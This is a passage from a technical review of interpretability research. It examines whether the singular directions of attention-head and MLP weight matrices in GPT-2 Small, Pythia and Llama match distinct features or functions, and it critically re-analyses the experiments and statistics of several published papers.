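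Replacing the first head's matrix with one of its singular directions at a time made the results clearer. The direction's strength cancels out of the score, so the score measures only how well the second head responds to what the direction writes. For the S-inhibition head 8.6 and the name mover 9.9, one of 8.6's directions scored five standard deviations above their average. The other S-inhibition heads also had a single dominant direction, and the duplicate token head 3.0 had two.

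To test whether these directions matter, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more attention head 9.9 pays to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the dominant direction from one S-inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the dominant direction in each of the four heads, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. It fell to 0.04 when they instead kept only the direction with the largest singular value in each head. A large singular value is therefore a poor indicator that a task uses a direction.

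The singular directions could also steer the model. Replacing the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one direction's output vector made head 9.9 avoid either the first name or the second, depending on the multiple, whatever the names were. This direction seems to carry only position, one of two signals that Wang and colleagues had separated but could not assign to particular heads. Swapping the signal along these directions between nearly identical prompts cut the logit difference by 97.5% and made the model give the other name 35% of the time. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose did somewhat better, at 111.5% and 45.1%.

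The same signal helps with longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one object missing, and the model had to name the missing object. They could direct head 9.9 to particular objects by setting three of the singular directions by hand, which raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. Each object corresponded to a region of this three-dimensional space, and the regions fragmented at around nine or ten objects. Nine positions cannot all have orthogonal directions in three dimensions, but this may not be a case of nine functions in superposition. Position in a list is ordered, so the head may be computing one function that varies along a surface.

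Singular directions did not match functions in every case. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant direction in the link between the previous token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5, one of the best-understood connections in GPT-2 Small. They also chose the heads because earlier work had already explained them.

According to Franco and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar idea for vision transformers, that the left and right singular vectors of a QK matrix are pairs of interacting features. Others reported interpretable singular vectors in OV matrices and MLP weights, and Ahmad and colleagues later used learned masks to link singular directions to distinct computations.

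Franco and Crovella asked which directions a head uses on a given input, in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They split an attention score into the contributions of the head's 64 singular directions, set aside the largest group of contributions that sums to zero or less, and called the rest the signal. The signal usually came from 20 or fewer directions, and often from two or three. Its size varied with the head's role:

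- Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, relied mainly on one direction.
- Head 8.6 used about six, nearly the same ones across 256 prompts.
- Head 3.0 used many. It detects identical tokens, so it has to compare them along every dimension it can.

When these heads were not attending strongly to any token, they used a completely different set of directions.

Removing the signal from what an earlier head wrote generally made the model worse at the task, and doubling it made the model better. Both interventions barely changed the residual stream, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 between before and after, yet they still affected the output. As a control, Franco and Crovella did the same with randomly chosen singular directions of the same head. About half of the heads they traced this way belonged to the original IOI circuit, and the traced heads included 69% of that circuit's members.

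In 2025, the same two researchers reported that features found through singular vectors causally affect a model's performance. They also found singular vectors that are almost identical across several heads, and called these vectors "control signals".

### A toy model with an attention head

None of this work explained why singular directions should match features. To study the question where they could see both, Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the 2022 toy model. The network still stores N features in D dimensions and tries to rebuild them, but it must also attend from one token to the right one of m others. A token is a sum of feature directions, and the researchers set how much each pair of features, one in the query token and one in the key token, should add to the attention score. The training loss is

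L = reconstruction error + λ × attention error

so the feature directions and the QK matrix change together.

With 20 features, 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed ten antipodal pairs, as in the original toy model. The researchers then added a head that should attend only when feature 0 is in the query and feature 1 is in the key. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, whose left singular vector lay along feature 0 and whose right singular vector lay along feature 1. These two features had become orthogonal to the other 18, which shared the remaining eight dimensions.

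### What the theorems assume

Three theorems and a corollary account for parts of this result. The first holds the features fixed and trains the head on a single pair, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. It assumes that each feature is present independently with the same probability, that the head has at least two keys to choose from, and that the features span all the dimensions. The best QK matrix then has rank one, with singular vectors proportional to

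Σ_X⁻¹ x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹ y₁

Here Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all the query features, and Σ_Y is the same sum for the key features. Multiplying by the inverse turns each singular vector away from the features that overlap with x₁ or y₁.

With only the features a and c from above, Σ is the matrix M, and a head that responds only to a has the singular vector (0.8, −0.6). This vector is 37° from a but perpendicular to c, so c doesn't activate it. The singular vector is the best detector for the feature, which is not always the feature's own direction. Multiplying it by Σ recovers the direction of a, but this requires knowing the other features.

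The theorem establishes less than it first appears to. If x₁ or y₁ is a weighted sum of the other features on its side, as is usual when there are more features than dimensions, no matrix can respond to this pair and give exactly zero for every other pair. The proof therefore defines the target attention using the least-squares approximation to the ideal, a matrix that already has the form above. It then only has to show that this target is the unique optimum for the trained head.

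If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity, so the singular vectors match x₁ and y₁ exactly, as the corollary states. The match can be exact even when features overlap. For example, the three gender vectors at 120° are evenly spread, so a head that detected only masculine words would have a singular vector exactly along the masculine vector.

The second theorem allows a slightly uneven spread. It measures the unevenness of each set of features by a number e, which is zero for a perfectly even spread. If e = 0.05 for both sets, the theorem guarantees that the singular vectors are within about 15° of the features. It gives no guarantee when e is above 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated e for GPT-2, using sparse autoencoder dictionaries as a stand-in for its features, and got values from 10 to 55 depending on the layer. An e of 10 means some direction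 carries 11 times its even share.

The theorem therefore can't be used to draw conclusions about GPT-2, so the researchers tested uneven features directly. They froze the toy model's features, stretched them along one random direction until e reached 50, and trained only the head on four pairs. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. They call this good alignment, but a random set of axes would score about 0.6, because the measure takes the best match among ten directions in a ten-dimensional space. Correcting the singular vectors with Σ improved the match considerably, as the first theorem suggests.

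The third theorem holds the QK matrix fixed and lets the features vary. It assumes two features on each side, with the first pair already matching the top singular vectors, and adds a penalty for overlap between the key features. If some arrangement gives the lowest possible attention error with no overlap, training will arrive at one with no overlap. This follows almost directly from the penalty. The theorem does describe the toy model, where the reconstruction error acts as such a penalty. A language model has no reconstruction term in its loss, although interference presumably makes its predictions somewhat worse.

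### Twenty pairs in one head

None of the three theorems covers the case that matters most here, a head that learns several functions while the features are still changing, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. In the largest, Franco and colleagues trained 100 features in 50 dimensions together with a head that had to attend to 20 pairs of them. The target scores fell in equal steps from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets.

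The residual stream of this model is in superposition, with twice as many features as dimensions, but the head is not. Its 20 functions lie on 20 orthogonal directions (orthogonal sharing). The features that the head uses became orthogonal, and the overlap moved to the features it ignores. A head can therefore have orthogonal functions even when the stream it reads from is in superposition.

A smaller run with four pairs shows how this happens. The leading left singular vector aligned with its feature by about step 1,500. By about step 4,000, the second singular vector had shifted too, and its feature then abruptly became orthogonal to the first. The remaining pairs followed in order of importance, with each new function using a direction that the earlier ones had left free.

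The result held when the researchers varied the number of features, the width of the head, the number of tokens, the random seed and the weight λ (over two orders of magnitude). But alignment broke down when features became rare, each appearing in about 4% of tokens or less, compared with 52% by default. Franco and colleagues plausibly attribute this to each pair appearing too rarely for the head to learn it. Still, networks have most reason to store sparse features in superposition.

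In every run they describe with several pairs, the pairs also had different target scores. This avoids the first two failures above, in which two functions of equal strength either blend or have arbitrary directions. Real heads could easily contain functions of similar strength. For example, if a head copies both first names and surnames, there is no obvious reason why it would copy one much more strongly than the other.

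### More pairs than dimensions

In an appendix, Franco and colleagues gave the head more pairs than it has dimensions. The model had 20 features in 10 dimensions and a head of dimension 5, and they raised the number of pairs from 5 to 10. This is strict superposition by construction, because the QK matrix has rank at most 5.

The strongest pairs each kept their own singular direction, while the weakest all shared the last one, which has the smallest singular value. With ten pairs, this means roughly four have their own directions and six share the fifth. The same pattern appeared in a head of dimension 10 with up to 20 pairs.

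Pairs that share a direction interfere with each other. If six pairs share one completely, any of their six query features will attract attention to any of their six key features, so the head responds to 36 combinations when it should respond to only six. The features can still point in different directions in the ten-dimensional residual stream, but the head uses only the component they share.

Interpreting this head through its singular directions works for the first four, which each correspond to one intended function, but fails for the fifth. The fifth responds to a dozen features with no shared meaning, and a researcher would either give it a vague label or dismiss it as noise, especially since its singular value is the smallest. Deleting it would disrupt all six weak functions together, so they would count as one function under the removal test. Arguably, the trained head has only five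 functions, the last being a crude rule that covers six of the intended ones.

In 2024, Franco and Crovella had expected a different arrangement, in which a small combination of singular vectors would correspond to each thing the head attends to. They started from the fact that, for two given vectors x and y, the rank-one matrix of fixed norm that gives the pair the highest score is proportional to xyᵀ. Training should therefore push singular directions towards the pairs the head needs to detect. But when those pairs are only nearly orthogonal, the singular vectors cannot match them all, so each pair would have to be spread across several singular vectors.

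In Adler's constructions with random codes, each relation uses all of a head's dimensions. No singular direction would match any one relation in such a head, so the method would fail every time instead of one time in five.

The toy head may have merged its weak pairs because features in these experiments are usually dense, which makes overlapping codes interfere more. Franco and colleagues describe no over-capacity runs with sparser features and call this part of their work preliminary, so a real head with too few dimensions could merge pairs, use overlapping codes, or do something else.

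### Looking for the match in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular directions match features. If so, and if a token pair contains only a few features the head responds to, a few singular directions should account for most of the pair's attention score. They call this sparse attention decomposition.

The softmax requires one adjustment. Adding the same number to every score leaves attention unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. The researchers therefore decomposed the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens, a quantity called relative attention. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the relative attention of the first token is 5 − 2 = 3. To measure how evenly the singular directions contribute to it, they used

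S = (average of |v|)² / average of v²

where v stands for the separate contributions. S is 1 if all the contributions are the same size and 1/64 if only one of the 64 is nonzero. Random contributions also score below 1. If they followed a normal distribution, S would be about 0.64.

In the toy model, S fell during training for token pairs that contained features of interest and stayed much higher for pairs that contained none. The researchers also measured S in Pythia-160M, a language model whose developers saved copies throughout its training, using one IOI prompt and 12 heads that earlier work had placed in the model's IOI circuit. Average S fell along a curve similar to the toy model's, and by the end of training, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. In GPT-2, most heads also needed only a few singular vectors across 128 IOI prompts,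 though the number varied with the head's role.

The low count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out positive contributions that only offset negative ones. If the 64 contributions were random numbers centred on zero, the four largest would be enough to reach a total one standard deviation above zero, and the nine largest would be enough to reach two. However, the count fell during training, which random numbers would not explain.

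The rotation control is more convincing. A decomposition could be sparse simply because a few singular values are much larger than the rest, and the sparsity would then not be evidence about features. To test this, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors of each Pythia head, kept the singular values unchanged, and recomputed S. S no longer fell over training. The trained directions must therefore fit the actual tokens in a way that arbitrary directions with the same singular values do not.

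The strongest contributions in Pythia also often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, which fits what Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2. The pattern may differ in vision models. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a few of the top singular directions dominate the interaction between queries and keys in a supervised vision transformer. The control would matter even more there, since large singular values alone could produce the sparsity.

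Passing the control does not establish that a singular direction is a feature. In the example with a and c, when both tokens contain a, the top singular direction supplies 1.28 of the score of 1.36, or 94%. The decomposition is about as sparse as it could be, even though the direction lies halfway between two functions. Sparsity is expected when directions match features, but blended directions can also produce it.

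Pythia also uses rotary position embeddings, as most recent language models do. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the head effectively has a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to their query and key scores. When Franco and colleagues added rotary embeddings to the toy model, the features still matched the singular vectors of the matrix for distance zero. Features whose importance did not depend on position moved into the slowly rotating parts of the head, where position makes little difference. The test used only four pairs, but it removes one reason to think the match is specific to GPT-2.

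### Shared streams and cone directions

Franco and colleagues studied one head at a time. In the toy model, the whole residual stream could adapt to that head, but in GPT-2 Small, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers use the stream. One head may need two features to be orthogonal when another does not, and there may be too few dimensions to meet every head's requirements. Several heads share "control signals", which suggests some coordination between them, but how a full model divides singular directions among features is an open question.

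They also did not examine features in real models directly. They cite earlier studies in which people could interpret singular directions, or change a model's behaviour through them, as evidence that the directions mean something. For example, the strength of head 9.9's signal in a token cleanly separated names from other words in the IOI prompts. Such cases show that some singular directions match features, but they come mostly from heads that researchers already understood, so they are weak evidence of how often the match holds elsewhere.

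Activations in language models such as GPT-2 tend to point into a narrow cone, so some directions are common to many features. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that at least some singular vectors may match these "cone directions". Such a direction could contribute heavily to a score because nearly every token contains it. Relative attention should remove part of this effect, since it subtracts whatever all the key tokens share, but it subtracts nothing from the query. Franco and colleagues argue that many singular vectors must be free of the problem because people have been able to interpret them, and they leave its extent to later work.

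## Masking singular directions in GPT-2 Small

Even where a singular direction matches a feature, a given task may not depend on it. In *Beyond Components* (NeurIPS 2025), Ahmad and colleagues looked for the directions that a task does depend on. They gave every singular direction in GPT-2 Small an adjustable weight and trained the weights to switch off as many directions as possible without changing the model's predictions much. They then examined what the remaining directions in a few heads respond to, and concluded that a single head or MLP layer contains "superposed and independent computations".

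This goes further than calling a head polysemantic, since independent computations should pass the two-way removal test.

### How the masks work

GPT-2 adds a fixed bias vector after each matrix multiplication. Ahmad and colleagues put a constant 1 in front of every stream vector and gave each matrix an extra row or column for the bias, so that one multiplication also adds the bias. They divided the output bias of each attention layer equally among its 12 heads. Because of the added constant, the singular vectors are orthogonal in 769 dimensions but not necessarily in the stream's own 768.

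They then decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head and the two matrices of every MLP layer. This gives about 37,000 directions for the whole model, half of them in the heads. Each direction k gets a mask mₖ between 0 and 1. In an OV matrix, a masked direction writes

sₖ uₖ [ mₖ (vₖ · x) + (1 − mₖ)(vₖ · x̃) ]

Here x is the matrix's input on the current prompt, and x̃ is its input on a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly and has a different answer. For example, the corrupted version of "So David is a really great friend, isn't" could have "Mary" in place of "David". If the activation along a direction is 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, a mask of 1 gives 4, a mask of 0 gives 1 and a mask of 0.5 gives 2.5. Replacing masked activations with corrupted ones keeps the inputs of later layers close to what they normally receive, which deleting them would not do.

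The mask therefore measures how much the task depends on the difference between the two prompts. If a direction has a value of 4 on both prompts, its output is the same whatever its mask, so training will set the mask to zero even if the direction is essential to the model's output on both prompts.

Masking a direction in a QK matrix does delete it, because no corrupted activations replace it. Adding them would have put a second similarity map through the head's single softmax. Ahmad and colleagues also worried that corrupted tokens might produce nearly the same attention scores as the real ones, and that training would then push a useful direction's mask to zero. But this can also happen in an OV matrix, as the last example shows. A QK mask near zero means that the model doesn't need the direction for this task, while an OV mask near zero means only that the model can use the direction's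 value from another prompt instead.

Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts all the masks together to minimise

L = KL(p ‖ p_masked) + λ Σₖ mₖ

The first term keeps the masked model's predictions close to the original ones, and the second (an L1 penalty) increases with every direction in use. With λ = 0.00015, a direction is worth keeping at full strength only if it lowers the KL divergence by more than 0.00015. This is a small threshold for a single direction, but with all 37,000 masks at 1, the total penalty would be about 5.6.

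### What the masks keep

Ahmad and colleagues trained separate masks for the IOI, Greater-Than and Gender Pronoun tasks. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" and should complete the second year with a number above 14. In the Gender Pronoun task, it should follow "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
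|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

A direction counts as kept if its mask is above 0.01. The 98.7% sparsity also reported for IOI includes directions whose singular value must be zero because of the matrix's rank. Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked model's top prediction is the same as the full model's.

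The pronoun masks preserve the model's behaviour quite well. The IOI result is more mixed, with a KL divergence of 0.21, about the same as when an even split between two names becomes 80 to 20. The masked model's top prediction also changes on nearly a quarter of the IOI prompts. For Greater-Than, the top prediction changes on two thirds of the prompts. This may be harmless, since any number from 15 to 99 correctly completes the example, but an accuracy figure would be needed to tell. Ahmad and colleagues describe the impact of pruning on both Greater-Than and the pronoun task as minimal, but the table supports this only for the pronoun task.

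Even these small percentages leave many directions. For IOI, 8.7% is about 3,200 directions. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 3,354 QK and OV directions in total, so the masks do not obviously describe the circuit more compactly than a list of heads does. The comparison is rough because the 3,200 include directions in MLP layers.

The masks recover much of the known circuit. In the QK matrices, name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers have the highest average masks, while heads outside the known circuits have masks close to zero. Ahmad and colleagues did not specify in advance which heads to look for, so the match is a useful check. It shows that the masks identify components that matter for the task, but it does not test whether each direction has its own function.

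Showing that singular directions are the right units requires comparing them with other directions. Ahmad and colleagues report that their learned selection gives a much lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or choosing directions at random, but Appendix B, which they cite for the figures, does not contain them. Even if it did, beating a random choice would show little, because the masks are trained on the task. A more informative baseline, similar to the rotation control, would randomly rotate each head's singular vectors and train new masks on the rotated directions. If these masks were just as sparse and accurate, the singular directions would have no special status.

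### Three name movers

To find out what the surviving directions do, Ahmad and colleagues looked at heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three name movers of the IOI circuit. They calculated how much each QK direction adds to the head's attention score for different tokens, looked for a pattern, and labeled the direction. They singled out three directions in head 9.6.

| Direction in head 9.6 | Proposed role | Learned mask | Values |
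|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | detects the first token | 0.53 | 20 to 25 times larger on the first token than on later ones |
| 7 | separates names from actions | 0.64 | names +3.52, actions −4.44 on average |
| 28 | marks names | 0.97 | first mentions 4.05 to 5.68, second mentions 2.07 to 3.69 |

In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", direction 7 gives +2.87 to "Jerry", +2.78 to "Mary", −4.33 to "went" and −4.17 to "gave". The values for the two names are almost equal, so direction 7 cannot explain why the head attends to one name over the other. The average gap between names and actions is about 8. The formula for these values suggests that they come before the division by √64. If so, the gap makes the head attend about 2.7 times as much to a name as to a verb, other things being equal.

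Direction 28 helps with the choice by lowering the share of attention on a name's second mention relative to its first. In the examples, "Kevin" scores 5.22 at its first mention and 2.07 at its second. Function words such as "the" (0.50) and "of" (0.15) score lower still. But "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, more than some of the repeated names, so "marks names" is only an approximate label. In IOI prompts, "and" stands between the two names, and its vector may contain information from the first one.

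These patterns seem real, but directions 7 and 28 probably do not perform independent functions. A name mover attends to names, prefers the one that has not occurred twice, and copies it. Direction 7 raises names over verbs, and direction 28 raises names over function words and first mentions over repeats. Together they seem to describe in more detail how head 9.6 does its one known job. The head that matches grammatical gender also needed two singular terms to carry out one rule.

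The same doubt applies to head 9.9. Ahmad and colleagues found that its direction 51 favours names, especially early ones, and that its direction 16 lowers the score of a repeated name by 2.31 on average compared with its first mention. They liken direction 16 to the S-inhibition heads. But in Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, so a name mover needs some direction that responds to their signal. Direction 16 could be that direction, which would make it part of the name mover's function rather than an additional function.

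In head 10.0, direction 6 gives its highest scores to names and places such as "Melissa", "Kelly" and "zoo", and direction 3 gives negative scores to words such as "a", "the" and "and". Direction 7 separates names from verbs, much as in head 9.6. Direction 20 supposedly favors the indirect object, but it does so in only 54% to 59% of cases, and guessing would achieve 50% if the comparison is with the other name. Ahmad and colleagues say that this is close to the model's own success rate, but their results table lists the full model's accuracy as 79%.

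The Greater-Than heads provide clearer evidence that one job can involve several directions. Head 9.1 attends to the last two digits of the first year, such as the "14" in 1314. Its direction 31 gives this token the highest score in every prompt, direction 3 in 99.8% of prompts, and four more directions in 73% to 91%. One of these four, direction 26, ranks the right token first as reliably as some directions with masks of 1, but its own mask is only 0.00003, apparently because the other directions make it unnecessary. When several directions do the same work, the L1 penalty favors keeping only as many as are needed, so a mask of zero does not show that a direction has no function.

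In head 6.9, by contrast, one direction dominates. Direction 2 always gives the year token its highest score, averaging 10.7, while the other directions do so in 50% to 83% of prompts, with averages below 5. All the percentages for this head are multiples of one sixth, so they may come from very few prompts. In head 5.5, several directions again pick out the year, one with an average score of 19.1. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as an ensemble in which orthogonal directions provide overlapping evidence. That seems right, so the number of surviving directions in a head can't be used to count its functions.

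### Is detecting the first token a function?

Direction 1 of head 9.6 is a first-token direction unrelated to names, which makes it the best candidate for a second function in that head. Ahmad and colleagues also found first-token directions in heads 9.9, 10.0, 9.1 and 5.5, in some cases across different tasks. They interpret these directions as a reusable mechanism for detecting the start of a sequence.

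However, the first token can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text affects its vector. In trained language models, this vector also often has a few coordinates that are far larger than those of any other token. Any direction that overlaps with such a vector will give a large value on the first token and much smaller values elsewhere, whether or not the head uses that direction to detect anything. Heads 9.9 and 10.0 each have two first-token directions, and since singular directions are orthogonal, the first token's vector must overlap with both. This is easier to explain as one unusual vector that overlaps with two directions than as two separate detectors. The "cone directions" that Franco and colleagues acknowledge raise a similar concern, since a head's singular vectors may reflect whatever is prominent in its inputs.

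Attending to the first token can still be useful. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. On this account, the direction effectively switches the name mover off when there is no name, by sending most of its attention to the first token. Suppose the first token has a score of 5 and ten other tokens have scores of 0. The first token then gets 94% of the attention. If one of the others is a name with a score of 8, the name gets 95% and the first token drops to 5%. If the first token scored 0 like the rest, the head would spread its attention evenly over all 11 tokens whenever there was no name, and write a meaningless average into the stream.

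Other work on GPT-2 supports this reading. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaced the attention patterns of heads with the outputs of short programs. Programs that attend mainly to the first token approximated a substantial fraction of the heads well. The heads that were easiest to replace appeared to be mostly "attention sinks", which focus their attention on one token and can be removed with almost no effect.

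The mask of 0.53 for direction 1 suggests that deleting the direction would have some effect on IOI, since a QK mask doesn't replace what it removes with corrupted activations. One could identify the effect by deleting the direction on text without names and measuring what head 9.6 then writes. If the head's output became larger and less relevant, direction 1 would be what turns the head off. If nothing changed, the direction would be an artefact of the first token's vector. Neither result would show that the head has a second function comparable to moving names.

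### Pronoun directions

The evidence for several functions is stronger in the OV matrices, where one can see what each direction writes. Multiplying a direction's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The weights fix the pattern of these logits, and the prompt determines only its strength and sign. Ahmad and colleagues call this fixed pattern a "logit receptor".

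They recorded the average activation of several receptors on prompts that call for "he" and prompts that call for "she".

| Head and direction | Strength | Favours | Learned mask | Activation, "he" prompts | Activation, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7, first | 9.23 | "their" | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| 9.7, second | 8.87 | "his" | 1.00 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| 10.9, first | 9.15 | "her" | 1.00 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
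| 10.9, second | 7.87 | "her" | 0.82 | −0.24 | 0.51 |
| 11.7, first | 22.07 | "her" | 0.00001 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 11.8, seventh | 6.52 | "his" | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.41 |
| 11.8, 24th | 4.32 | "their" | 0.87 | −0.28 | −0.14 |

Head 9.7 is the clearest case. One direction favours "his" and another favours "their". Both directions have masks of 1, and their output vectors are orthogonal. Head 11.8 has a similar pair. If "his" and "their" belong to different functions, this is orthogonal sharing, with two functions using two directions in a head that has room for more than 60 directions.

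But these prompts do not establish that the two directions have different functions. Every prompt names one person, so "they" is never the expected pronoun. The activation of the "their" direction still differs between the two kinds of prompt (−0.33 against −0.17), so both directions respond to gender in this test. Prompts about two people, such as "So David and Mary are great friends, aren't", would show whether the "their" direction tracks number. Without that test, we can't rule out that head 9.7 uses both directions for a single function, choosing a pronoun.

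The activation of the "their" direction is also negative in both contexts, so the head lowers the logit of "their" and raises the logits of the tokens at the opposite end of the direction, which the published table doesn't list. The label therefore describes tokens that the head suppresses in these contexts. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by interpreting the two ends of a singular vector separately.

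In head 10.9, two singular directions favour "her", and their activations rise and fall together, so they look like one function spread over two directions. Their strengths, 9.15 and 7.87, are fairly close, which makes the exact directions more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

Head 11.7 shows that the masks miss effects that are about the same on every prompt. Its first direction has by far the largest strength in the table and strongly favours "her", but its activation is almost the same for both genders, so it raises the logits of feminine pronouns by about the same amount on every prompt. Because the corrupted prompt gives nearly the same value as the original, the mask falls to almost zero. Ahmad and colleagues reasonably conclude that the direction does not help to distinguish the genders. It may still matter for the final prediction, because other heads would have to outweigh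 it whenever the answer is "he".

### Swapping the pronoun signal

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether these directions cause the model's choice of pronoun. For each gender direction with a high mask, they averaged the activation over "he" prompts and over "she" prompts. They replaced the activation on each prompt with the average for the opposite gender, multiplied the change by an amplification factor, and added the result to the residual stream after the last layer. The logit difference is the correct pronoun's logit minus the opposite pronoun's logit.

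| Amplification | "he" prompts: logit difference | Flipped | "she" prompts: logit difference | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the edit | 2.53 | | 2.84 | |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

At natural strength, the swap flips most "he" prompts but hardly any "she" prompts. Flipping all prompts in both directions requires amplifying the swap, and a logit difference of −42 is far outside the model's normal range. The paper's introductory claim that such interventions can "reliably" control the model's predictions therefore rests mainly on edits several times larger than the signal they are meant to imitate.

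The asymmetry at natural strength is odd, because the average edit for "she" prompts is exactly the reverse of the one for "he" prompts. The other rows of the table may explain it. Between amplifications of 1 and 2, the logit difference falls by 2.72 on "he" prompts and 2.74 on "she" prompts, so the two edits are about equally effective. But extending those lines back to an amplification of zero, where there is no edit, gives 1.62 and 3.75 instead of the measured 2.53 and 2.84. Ahmad and colleagues also ran versions that swapped only the masculine directions on "he" prompts or only the feminine ones on "she" prompts, and extending those results back to zero gives nearly the same values, 1.64 and 3.75.

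Something other than the swap thus seems to add about 0.9 in favour of "she" to every edited prompt, perhaps a difference in how they calculated the logits before and after the edit. Without it, the swap at natural strength would leave "he" prompts at about −0.2 and "she" prompts at about 0.1, so roughly half of each would flip. This is a calculation from the published averages, and rerunning the code could settle it. (The published summary also contains an arithmetic slip. It gives the changes for the masculine-only and feminine-only swaps at an amplification of 20 as −21.38 and −19.93, but the averages beside them imply −20.68 and −30.43.)

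Even after this correction, a few directions in a few heads seem to carry about half of the pronoun information that reaches the output. Going from an average "he" prompt to an average "she" prompt changes the gap between the two pronouns by 2.53 + 2.84 = 5.37, and swapping the gender directions at natural strength changes it by about 2.7.

The edit is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues made it after the last layer, so it could not affect any head or MLP layer. Normally, a change in the output of head 9.7 would alter the input of heads 10.9 and 11.8, which might strengthen or cancel it. Only normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer, so adding a large multiple of a vector that favours "her" and "she" there is bound to raise the logit of "she", whatever role the vector plays in the model.

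Ahmad and colleagues also point out that the directions contribute additively. Each unit of amplification changes the logit difference by 1.04 for the masculine directions, by 1.70 for the feminine ones, and by 2.74, the sum of the two, for all of them together. But the final steps are close to linear for small edits, so the effects of any two vectors added at the same place would also sum. The additivity is therefore not evidence that the directions work independently inside the model.

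### Removing one function and keeping the others

Ahmad and colleagues write that if the directions are responsible for a behaviour, altering them should change the output predictably "while leaving other computations intact". This is the right standard for a causal test, but they address only the first half of it in their experiments. They do not remove one function of a head and check that its other functions survive.

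No experiment intervenes on a single direction in the three name movers. Their labels come from reading activations, and the only causal evidence comes from the masks, which are trained together. The pronoun experiment swaps directions in several heads at once. Even its masculine-only version involves more than one head, so it does not isolate the "his" direction of head 9.7.

The pseudocode for the swap records a "they" logit as well as the gap between "he" and "she", but no published table reports the "they" logit. If it did not change when the gender did, that would be some evidence that the "his" and "their" directions are separate. The test would be limited, because an edit after the last layer cannot change how strongly the "their" direction of head 9.7 responds. The "they" logit could change only through the direct effect of the edited vectors on it.

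A proper two-way removal test of head 9.7 would take little compute. The first step would be to replace the activation of the "his" direction inside the head with its average over all prompts, then measure the choice between "he" and "she" on prompts about one person and the preference for "they" on prompts about two. The second step would be to do the same with the "their" direction. If replacing each direction impaired only the matching behaviour, and replacing random directions of equal strength impaired neither, head 9.7 would be a well-supported case of two functions in one head.

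The existing masks could also provide a first indication. Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate set for each of the three tasks, so one could check whether two tasks that share a head rely on the same directions in it. Different directions would suggest separate functions. For head 9.6, however, they report that directions 1 and 7 behave the same way on different tasks. This supports the idea that the directions have stable roles, but it doesn't indicate that the head switches functions between tasks.

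The closest thing to a removal test since then was done on a different model, Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. Cho and colleagues automatically labelled the three strongest singular vectors of every head. In head 25 of layer 11, the second QK direction matches words for festivals with words for months, holidays and seasonal events, and the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". Setting this one singular value to zero damaged that attention pattern. Other singular vectors in the same head respond to position, which looks like a different job. A full test would also check whether the position behaviour survived the deletion, which the main results do not show.

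Many of Cho and colleagues' labels predicted the activations well, scoring above 0.9, where guessing would score 0.14. They don't treat this as evidence that the directions are meaningful, because earlier studies found that automatic labelling also produces plausible descriptions of random features. The same caution applies to labels that people assign by hand to a few chosen directions, as in the name mover analyses.

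Other researchers have cited the masking results without repeating them. Franco and colleagues list them among the evidence that singular vectors match features. Their experiments on GPT-2 measure how many directions contribute to a head's attention, but don't test the roles proposed for head 9.6. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in a reference set of heads with documented roles, and labels all three only as name movers.

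Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only GPT-2 Small on standard tasks, that treating each matrix separately can hide effects that arise between components, and that masks chosen to preserve the output do not establish what each direction causes. They also say they assume, without formal justification, that singular directions are linked to meaningful subroutines. The masks can only turn fixed singular directions up or down, so if a function lies between two of them, the method has to keep both or lose part of the function. They suggest allowing small adjustments to the directions during training. This would help with functions that are slightly misaligned with the singular directions, but not with strict superposition as long as the directions stay orthogonal.

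## Singular directions in MLP layers

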